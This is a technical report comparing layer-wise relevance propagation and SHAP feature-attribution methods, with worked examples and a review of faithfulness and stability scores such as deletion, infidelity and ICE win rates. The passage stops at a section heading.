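# Faithfulness and stability as criteria for judging feature-attribution explanations

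## How LRP and SHAP assign importance to inputs

A feature-attribution explanation assigns each input feature a number, called its attribution, for how much the feature contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. People use these explanations for models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. Many of these models are used in lending or medicine, where someone may later have to account for a decision. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute attributions, and they often give different results.

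*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who work with these tools. One of them described a loan denial that two methods explained differently. In the first explanation, the applicant's bankruptcy was a top feature and pushed towards denial, while in the second it pushed against denial. The data scientist considered the prediction trustworthy only under the first explanation.

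Of the 25, 21 had often encountered some form of disagreement. Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one, if any, they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientist used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Faithfulness and stability are a better basis for choosing an attribution method than personal preference. Faithfulness is the degree to which attributions match the behaviour of the model they explain. Stability is the degree to which attributions stay the same under a stated change. That change may be a slight change to the input that does not alter the prediction (input stability), a second run of the same method (repeatability) or retraining the model from scratch (retraining stability).

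This report compares layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, 2015) and SHapley Additive exPlanations (SHAP, 2017). LRP works backwards from a neural network's output through its layers, dividing the output among the inputs by fixed rules. SHAP measures how the output changes when inputs are missing and averages the changes over all possible combinations of missing inputs.

### Local and global attributions

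An attribution is local when it concerns a single prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives an example in which a model puts the average patient's risk at 10% and one patient's risk at 15%. Age accounts for +2 percentage points of the difference, blood pressure for +4 and current medications for −1, which add up to +5. A negative attribution means that the feature pushed the output down, not that the feature is unimportant.

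Written generally, for a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $n$ features,

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n$$

where $\phi_0$ is the starting point (the 10%) and each $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. Explanations of this form are "additive".

A global attribution describes the model as a whole and is usually an average of local attributions over many cases. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data-protection law, averages individual SHAP values to form its global explanations. The hospital model in *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* provides SHAP values at both levels, so staff can look at one patient or at the model's general behaviour. But if a feature adds 4 points for half the patients and subtracts 4 for the other half, its plain average is zero, even though it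 changed every prediction. Analysts often average the absolute values to avoid this, but doing so removes the direction of the effect.

Both kinds of attribution describe the model's arithmetic, not causes in the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that a causal reading needs further assumptions that people rarely state. An attribution of +4 for blood pressure, for example, doesn't predict what would happen to the patient on a blood-pressure drug.

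### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* for image classifiers, where the attributions of single pixels form a heatmap over the image. They call an attribution "relevance" and use the term for hidden neurons as well as inputs.

In an ordinary network, a neuron $j$ receives a contribution $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ from each neuron $i$ in the layer below, where $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection. Neuron $j$ adds these contributions and a constant bias $b_j$ to get $z_j$, then applies a non-linear function to $z_j$ and passes the result to the layer above.

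LRP first runs the network forwards in the normal way and keeps all these values. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the output itself. Then each neuron hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. This is the basic rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \, R_j$$

A neuron usually feeds several neurons above it, so it receives several such shares, and its own relevance is their sum:

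$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

After computing the relevance of every neuron in one layer, LRP does the same for the layer below, and continues until it reaches the inputs. If a neuron's contribution has the opposite sign to the total $z_j$, its share has the opposite sign to the relevance being distributed. This is how negative attributions arise for a positive output.

Bach and colleagues build the method around a conservation principle. The shares that leave a neuron should add up to the relevance that the neuron had, so that every layer's total equals the output:

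$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots$$

Biases complicate this. A bias is part of $z_j$ but is not an input, and under the basic rule the shares that reach the neurons below add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

and the bias absorbs the difference, or injects it when $b_j/z_j$ is negative. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that the input relevances sum exactly to the output only when all biases are zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero as a check that someone has programmed LRP correctly.

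Conservation is also a limited guarantee, because it fixes only the total relevance. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count against the outcome. They present LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so someone still has to choose a rule.

The basic rule has a practical defect too. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −4.99 and has no bias. Its total is 0.01, and the rule multiplies its relevance by 500 for the first input and by −499 for the second. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small positive constant $\varepsilon$ that pushes the denominator away from zero:

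$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

The sign of zero counts as positive. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 reduces the multipliers to about 45 and −45. The constant absorbs some relevance, and a very large one absorbs almost all of it.

The alpha-beta and gamma rules are also common. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, multiplying them by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which sum to 1. The gamma rule increases the network's positive weights by a factor before distributing the relevance. Practitioners mix rules within one network. For example, *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* pairs the basic rule at the output layer with a gamma rule. Since "we used LRP" doesn't specify the propagation rules or their settings, the recommendations in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence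 (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) include reporting both explicitly.

LRP requires access to the model's weights and activations, so someone who can only send inputs and read predictions cannot use it. It also requires a suitable rule for each type of layer, and researchers had to design new ones for transformers, the networks behind modern language models. One version that Arras and colleagues apply to BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3 treats the attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others, as constants.

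### A worked example

A model with two inputs is enough to see the rules at work:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

This is a network of one neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, known as a ReLU, turns negative totals into zero. The bias acts as a threshold, since the inputs must sum to more than 1 before the output is above zero.

At the input (2, 1) the contributions are $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$. The total is $z = 2 + 1 - 1 = 2$, and the output is 2. So the relevance to divide is $R = 2$, and the basic rule gives

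- first input: $(2/2) \times 2 = 2$
- second input: $(1/2) \times 2 = 1$
- bias: $(-1/2) \times 2 = -1$

The LRP attributions are (2, 1). They sum to 3, and adding the bias's contribution of −1 gives the output of 2. With the epsilon rule and a deliberately large $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the denominator becomes 2.5 and the attributions shrink to (1.6, 0.8).

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, taken over all possible orders in which the players could join one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made this the basis of SHAP, with the input features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

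If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr)$$

The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds to the subset $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features.

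Computing $v(S)$ is difficult because most models cannot run with an input missing. The absent features need substitute values, called the baseline. The baseline can be a row of zeros, the average of the data, or a collection of real cases over which one averages the model's output. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the model's expected output given the features that are present. Because that is hard to compute, they approximate it, for instance by filling the gaps with values from the data as though the features were independent of each other. With no features present, this gives the model's average output, which serves as the starting point, like the 10% average risk.

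The worked example uses zeros as the baseline, so the four outputs to compare are $f(0,0) = 0$, $f(2,0) = 1$, $f(0,1) = 0$ and $f(2,1) = 2$. The two features can be added in two orders, each with probability one half.

| Order of arrival | First input adds | Second input adds |
|---|---|---|
| First input, then second | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Second input, then first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

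The Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5). They sum to 2, the difference between the output at (2, 1) and the output at the baseline.

The two methods therefore disagree even about a single neuron, though neither is wrong, because they treat the threshold differently. LRP assigns the −1 to the bias and leaves each input with its full contribution. In the Shapley calculation, whichever input is added first has to overcome the threshold, so the inputs share the reduction. Bach and colleagues do allow the bias's share to be redistributed to the inputs, and if each input takes half of the −1, the LRP attributions also become (1.5, 0.5). But the two methods don't match for all inputs. At (2, 0.5), the same equal division gives (1.5, 0), while the Shapley values are (1.25, 0.25).

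Lundberg and Lee support their division with a theorem showing that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions sum to the output (local accuracy), absent features get zero (missingness), and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of other features (consistency). However, the theorem does not specify what "absent" means, so changing the baseline used to represent absent features changes which attributions have these properties.

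They also compared SHAP's attributions with people's own. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only one of fever and cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is 1, because it adds 5 if it arrives first and takes away 3 if it arrives second, and the Shapley value averages the two. In this task and another about dividing winnings, participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. This is decent evidence that people find the division natural, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, because faithfulness depends on how well the attributions match the model.

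### Estimators and neighbouring methods

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of features, and $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets, so 28 features have more than 268 million. In practice, "SHAP" therefore means one of several shortcuts, which three other attribution methods help explain. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the results, weighting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences backwards through the network. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradient, its sensitivity to each input feature, along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input.

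The main versions of SHAP are these:

- KernelSHAP evaluates the model on a random sample of subsets and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted linear regression, which requires nothing from the model except predictions.
- TreeSHAP exploits the structure of decision trees to compute the values exactly and quickly, but works only for tree-based models.
- DeepSHAP approximates the values for neural networks by averaging DeepLIFT attributions over a set of reference inputs (50 random samples in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*).

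Because KernelSHAP uses sampling, a second run can return different values. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) opens with a loan denial for which two runs of a SHAP estimator highlight different features.

DeepSHAP has a different weakness, which is that its results can differ from the exact Shapley values even for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline, where Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact. The worked example is such a network. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the neuron's total rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while its output rises by only 2. DeepLIFT's standard rule for such a neuron scales each input's contribution by 2/3, which gives about (1.33, 0.67), whereas the exact Shapley values were (1.5, 0.5). Integrated gradients gives the same pair as DeepLIFT, since the gradient is zero for the first third of the line from baseline to input and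 1 for the rest.

Such differences also appear on real data. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on tasks that include German credit records, and finds that they sometimes disagree on the direction or size of a feature's importance. Its case studies treat agreement between the methods as evidence that a pattern is not just an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that the pattern is correct. This evidence is weaker than it would be if the methods were independent, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values and should agree for that reason alone.

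LRP and SHAP have much less in common in how they calculate importance. Ullah, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data Using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, applied both to a neural network that predicts which customers will leave a telephone company. The data covered 7,043 customers, with 28 features after preparation. LRP ranked a month-to-month contract first, phone service second and fibre-optic internet third. SHAP ranked fibre-optic internet first, the customer's tenure second and a month-to-month contract third. The study's 2020 preprint, *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Structured Data using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also reported computing times of one to two seconds for LRP and 108 seconds for SHAP.

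The two rankings overlap considerably, and their differences might not matter to a marketing department, but they would matter to an analyst checking the network for age bias. SHAP ranked the customer's senior-citizen status fifth among the 28 features, while LRP tied it for last with ten others, so only the SHAP ranking would have given the analyst a reason to look further.

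## How faithfulness is scored

An analyst can't tell from either ranking of the telephone company's features whether the network relies on a customer's age. To find out, the analyst has to change the inputs and compare the network's response with the attributions. Faithfulness scores express this comparison as a number, and there are many ways to calculate them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

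An attribution is plausible if it matches what a person would consider important, but a plausible attribution may not be faithful. Plausibility is a tempting test because people can check it by eye. If a network labels a photo "dog", a heatmap that highlights the dog looks right even if the network has learned to recognise the grass that dogs usually stand on. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the grass and look wrong.

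Many evaluations compare attributions with boxes that people drew around objects or words that people marked as evidence. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can match these annotations perfectly and still be unfaithful, because the model may rely on something that people did not mark.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how closely plausibility and faithfulness are correlated. They used pairs of sentences in which people had marked the words that show how one sentence bears on the other. For each of three language models, they computed a faithfulness score and the overlap between the marked words and the 20% of words with the highest attributions. The correlation between overlap and faithfulness was within 0.04 of zero for every model. With roughly 400 examples per model, the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.1, but probably not one strong enough to make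 plausibility a useful substitute for faithfulness.

A faithful explanation will show a spurious pattern if the model relies on one, so faithfulness doesn't mean that the model is right.

The most direct test would compare attributions with how the model actually works, but that requires a model whose workings researchers already know. Sarpong and Commey describe one way to create such a model for text. Researchers plant a word in the training data that gives away the correct label, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. Ordinary models have no planted word, so researchers alter the input and see how the output changes.

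### Removing or keeping the top features

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write eight common scores in one notation and find that each involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

Let $x_{\setminus S}$ be the input $x$ with the features in $S$ removed, let $x_S$ be the input with only those features kept, and let $T_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest attributions. For a classifier, $f$ is the score, usually the probability, of the class that the model predicts for the unmodified $x$.

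The deletion test, or pixel-flipping, removes features one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and records the output after each step. If the attributions are faithful, the output should fall quickly. One summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall over $L$ steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \bigl( f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T_k}) \bigr)$$

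A higher score is better. The original experiments used squares of 9 by 9 pixels as features and replaced them with random pixel values. Another version sets the deleted pixels to zero and reports the area under the curve, so a lower score is better.

The direction of a deletion curve also depends on what it plots. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) plots the size of the change in a forecast instead of the forecast itself, so its deletion curve rises when an attribution is faithful. Anyone comparing published deletion scores has to check which quantity each curve plots.

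The area under the curve also depends on where the curve starts. A detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present can fall less from 40% than from 90%, so detections that start at 40% tend to have a smaller area and their explanations look more faithful. To account for this, *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) groups detections by starting confidence and compares explanations only within a group.

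The insertion test works in the opposite direction. It starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, again beginning with the highest attribution. The score is the area under the resulting curve, or roughly

$$\mathrm{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{k=0}^{n} f(x_{T_k})$$

and higher is better, because the right pixels should bring the prediction back early.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same two ideas to text, usually with a single set $R$ of top-ranked words:

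$$\mathrm{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}) \qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

To measure comprehensiveness, evaluators remove the words in $R$, and a larger fall means a more faithful explanation. To measure sufficiency, they remove all the other words, and a smaller fall, which gives a lower score, means a more faithful explanation. They don't replace the removed words, so the text gets shorter. Evaluators sometimes average the scores over several sizes of $R$, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

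These two scores can disagree when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a film review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word is enough for a positive prediction. An explanation that picks only "wonderful" does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for tabular data, use a gentler alteration. They leave every feature in place and add a small amount of random (Gaussian) noise to some of them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds noise to the top $k$ features, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds noise to the rest:

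$$\mathrm{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl| f(x) - f(x + \text{noise on } T_k) \bigr| \qquad \mathrm{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl| f(x) - f(x + \text{noise outside } T_k) \bigr|$$

A high PGI and a low PGU indicate a faithful explanation. The benchmark reports the area under each metric's curve as $k$ varies. Both metrics use the absolute change in the output, so increases and decreases count equally.

SHAP did poorly on these scores. For a logistic regression trained on home-equity credit data, its PGI was 0.045, barely above the 0.039 of random attributions, while LIME and the plain gradient both reached 0.076. In a logistic regression, a small change to a feature moves the output roughly in proportion to the feature's coefficient, whatever the applicant's value. A SHAP value is closer to the coefficient multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average. A feature with a large coefficient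 therefore gets a SHAP value near zero if the applicant is average on it, which lowers SHAP's PGI. Gradient × Input, which also multiplies by the feature's value, scored a similar 0.046. PGI is higher for explanations that identify which features the output is most sensitive to near the applicant's values, which is not what SHAP computes.

### Comparing attributions with output changes

All of these scores use only how an explanation ranks the features, so one that gives a bankruptcy 40 points and income 2 points gets the same scores as one that gives them 3 and 2. Two other scores use the points.

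Faithfulness correlation draws random subsets of a fixed size $m$, replaces the features in each subset with baseline values, and correlates the fall in output with the sum of the removed attributions:

$$\mathrm{Correlation} = \mathrm{corr}_{|S| = m} \Bigl( f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}), \; \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Bigr)$$

The best score is 1. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution changes nothing.

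Infidelity does penalise errors of scale. It subtracts a random amount $I_i$ from each feature and measures the squared error between the change that the attributions predict and the actual change:

$$\mathrm{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I \Bigl( \sum_i I_i \phi_i - \bigl( f(x) - f(x - I) \bigr) \Bigr)^2$$

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. The tester chooses the distribution of $I$, which can represent anything from slight noise to complete removal of a few features. In this formula, $\phi_i$ is a rate, the change in output per unit of change in the input. LRP and SHAP attributions are amounts, so the tester must first divide each one by the change in input that a full deletion causes. The predicted change in output for a full deletion is then the sum of the deleted inputs' attributions.

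Sarpong and Commey note that, for any chosen distribution of alterations, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit to the observed changes in the model's output. The best explanation by this score therefore depends on which alterations the tester chooses.

### Scoring the worked example

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ gives an output of 2 at (2, 1), where the LRP attributions are (2, 1) and the Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5). If deleting an input means setting it to zero, deleting the first input alone lowers the output by 2, and deleting the second alone lowers it by 1. The LRP attributions match both changes, while the Shapley values are each 0.5 too low. But deleting both inputs lowers the output by 2, which equals the sum of the Shapley values, whereas the LRP attributions sum to 3.

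| Score at (2, 1) | Better | LRP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output after 0, 1 and 2 deletions | falls quickly | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top input | higher | 2 | 2 |
| Sufficiency of the top input | lower | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation, deleting one input at a time | higher | 1 | 1 |
| Infidelity, deleting one input at a time | lower | 0 | 0.25 |
| Infidelity, deleting both inputs | lower | 1 | 0 |

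The first three scores cannot distinguish the methods, because both methods rank the first input higher. The correlation cannot either, since with only two subsets it is 1 for any attributions in the right order. PGI would be the same even if an explanation ranked the inputs the wrong way round, because near (2, 1) a small change to either input has the same effect on the output.

Infidelity does separate LRP and SHAP, but which one scores better depends on the mix of deletions. LRP scores better if fewer than a fifth of the tests delete both inputs, and SHAP does if more do. No attribution can match every test, because deleting the inputs separately lowers the output by 2 and 1, which add up to 3, while deleting both lowers it by only 2. If the three deletions are equally common, the best possible attributions are about (1.67, 0.67), which lie between those of the two methods.

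Neither win is strong evidence that the method is faithful. SHAP always passes the joint deletion test if the test uses SHAP's own baseline, because its attributions sum to the change in output by construction. LRP matches perfectly at (2, 1) but not everywhere. At (2, 0.5), the output is 1.5 and deleting the first input lowers it by 1.5, but LRP attributes 2 to that input. The Shapley values there are (1.25, 0.25), and their infidelity for single deletions is 0.06, compared with 0.13 for LRP.

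### When faithfulness criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts also occur beyond LRP and SHAP. They construct a model with four on/off features that scores 20 on an input with all four on. Turning off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations, computing sufficiency and comprehensiveness from the top two features of each.

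| Explanation | Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation first, so any two criteria put some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature. But the third and fourth features can substitute for each other, so deleting either one lowers the score only a little, while deleting both lowers it by 19. Only Explanation C ranks these two features highest. The model is fairly ordinary, since turning on a feature never lowers its score.

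Faithfulness scores often rank methods differently in experiments too. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method that ranked highest on one score often ranked lowest on another. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) tests explanations of models that divide images into regions. A method that alters parts of the image did best on deletion, while a gradient method did best on insertion, which tended to favour heatmaps covering a broader area.

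Shanklin and colleagues argue that these scores conflict because they measure different things, so it is a mistake to treat the conflicts as measurement error and look for the most accurate score. A list of attributions can be read as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out a few decisive features, and each reading requires a different test. Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing the test based on what the explanation is supposed to explain, which rules govern it, and what purpose it serves.

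Shanklin and colleagues apply this to credit denials in the United States, where lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that computes Shapley values relative to the profile of an approved applicant and reports the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues first consider which approved profile to use, and favour one close to the approval threshold because the notice should explain why this applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every predictor.

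Factors that act together are harder to rank. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors each have a Shapley value of 2, so a notice that lists two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

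Testing one factor at a time doesn't solve the problem in general. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

The argument explains well why no single score will settle the matter, but it mostly narrows the choice of criterion. It works best if evaluators commit to a criterion before they compute any scores. Otherwise they can pick whichever one favors their preferred method and still justify the choice.

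### Inputs the model never saw

The main objection to deletion tests is that they create inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. For example, a test may cover parts of a photograph with grey squares or reduce a film review to two adjectives. When the output falls after a deletion, the cause may be the loss of important information or just the strangeness of the input. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier experiments showing that this strangeness alone can account for an explanation's apparent faithfulness.

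*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if both the attribution predicts the effects of certain changes to the input and the model's training included inputs changed in that way. Under this definition, most deletion tests of ordinary models would be invalid.

This objection does not always apply. Some models are trained on data with missing values, such as loan applications with blank fields, and zero may be a normal value for an input. The objection is serious for images and text, though, and researchers have responded to it in several ways.

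RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) removes the top-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. If the attributions are faithful, accuracy should fall much further than after random removal. Because the new model is trained on data with the gaps, inputs with missing features are no longer unlike its training data. But ROAR requires retraining for each fraction of features removed, and it tests a model other than the one that made the decision. If income and home value are collinear and the original model used income but not home value, a new model trained without income can use home value instead and remain accurate. ROAR would then give a poor score to an explanation that correctly identified income.

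Retraining can also leak information. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes how work on a later method, ROAD, showed that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. If the deleted pixels form the outline of a dog, a retrained network can still classify the image as a dog. ROAD avoids retraining and fills the gaps with estimated values. Other researchers fill them with a generative model, which produces more realistic images, but then someone has to check the generative model too.

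The F-Fidelity method fine-tunes the model to handle altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that this shows how faithful an explanation would be if the model understood such inputs, whereas an audit examines the model in use. The same objection applies to ROAR, and it is hard to answer when someone is investigating a particular decision.

To avoid a sharp cut between kept and removed words, "soft" tests for text keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled to between 0 and 1, and otherwise blank out its internal representation. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can score better simply by giving high attributions to many words, because this keeps more of the text and so preserves more of the prediction. On film reviews, random attributions kept about 80 words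 on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20. The random attributions scored 0.132 on the soft version of sufficiency, for which higher is better, and the gradient methods scored less than 0.09. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, beat the random attributions.

Their correction raises each method's attributions to a single power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. Random attributions then drop to last place on average in soft sufficiency, but the real methods generally beat them only when the test keeps more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order or the models need more context than a few words provide. The corrected test still blanks out representations, so it reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but doesn't remove it.

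### Comparison with random explanations

A simpler response to the objection is to accept the damage and measure it by also deleting features at random. If random deletion lowers the output just as much, the drop is not evidence that the attributions are faithful. The sales-forecasting study made this comparison on 30 series of sales data and found that deleting data points in order of attribution changed the forecasts significantly faster than deleting them in random order.

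Basu and Chakraborty build a whole framework on this idea, called Intervention-Consistent Explanation (ICE). It takes the top 20% of words as the set $R$ and measures how much of the prediction survives when the model sees only those words:

$$\mathrm{Retention}(R) = \frac{f(x_R) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}$$

Here $f(\varnothing)$ is the output for an empty text. ICE then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets with the same number of words. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance has a win rate of about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55–60% weakly faithful, 50–55% near-random, and anything lower "anti-faithful".

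In one example, a model gives the text "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 78% probability of being positive, and the explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only these two words the probability is 72%, and with no words it is 50%. Retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. The explanation scores higher than 46 of the 50 random word pairs, for a win rate of 92%.

ICE also varies whether it deletes the other words or replaces them. Replacement, called retrieval infill, keeps the text the same length and draws words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that would give away the label. In the example, infill reduces retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

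The main experiment covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, with 500 texts from each. It tests attributions from attention weights and from gradients, but not LRP or SHAP. For attention, 5 of the 28 model-dataset combinations crossed the 55% line when the removal method changed. The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%.

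Neither removal method is always more lenient. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, while infill usually gave higher rates on long film reviews, where deletion leaves only a fifth of the text. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results from both and treating the gap as uncertainty about the explanation.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%. Only two of the 18 were below 40%, so many were close to chance, although Basu and Chakraborty describe these explanations as worse than random. Gradient explanations account for 14 of the 18. In some of the clearest failures, the gradient gave the highest attribution to the word "a" at the start of a sentence and ignored the adjectives.

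A score can be misleading without a random reference. Basu and Chakraborty applied both ordinary comprehensiveness and the ICE win rate to steps in language models' written reasoning, across 120 combinations of model, task and metric. The two measures gave conflicting results in 53 cases, and in 49 of these the ordinary score was favourable while the win rate was not. For one model answering common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was a seemingly excellent 0.95, but the win rate was 19% because removing almost any steps would have changed the output just as much.

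The choice of removal method still matters when explanations are compared with random ones. In a small test on GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when words were deleted, but about 13% when they were replaced with a mask or padding symbol. Basu and Chakraborty left such symbols out of their main experiment because they make this type of model produce degenerate outputs. That is sensible, but it means someone has to judge which alterations a model can handle before the win rates can be meaningfully interpreted.

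## How stability is scored

Like a faithfulness test, a stability test changes something, but it then checks whether the attributions stay the same. Researchers use the word "stability" for at least three properties, which differ in what the test changes.

### Three kinds of stability

| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Input stability | The input, slightly | The model and its prediction |
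| Repeatability | Only the random numbers that the method draws | The model and the input |
| Retraining stability | The model, trained again (for example with another random seed) | The input and the method |

A method can be stable in one sense but not in another. LRP is perfectly repeatable. Because it uses no random numbers, two runs on the same network and input give identical attributions. But near a point where a neuron switches off, a slight change to the input can reduce all of LRP's attributions to zero.

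Exact Shapley values are just as repeatable, but they describe one trained model, and a second model trained on the same data may use the features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. In its example of 50 models trained on breast-cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the SHAP ranking 48% of the time, so their order in any single model is nearly random.

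KernelSHAP can fail even the repeatability test because of its sampling noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses one simple score, the percentage of cases in which the top feature differs between at least two runs.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" in a different sense. It treats an explanation as a set of selected features and calls it stable if adding a few more features doesn't change the model's prediction. This is a property of the prediction, not of the attributions, and it is closer to sufficiency than to any of the three kinds of stability above. In one image example, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same regions but had very different stability scores.

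### Absolute changes

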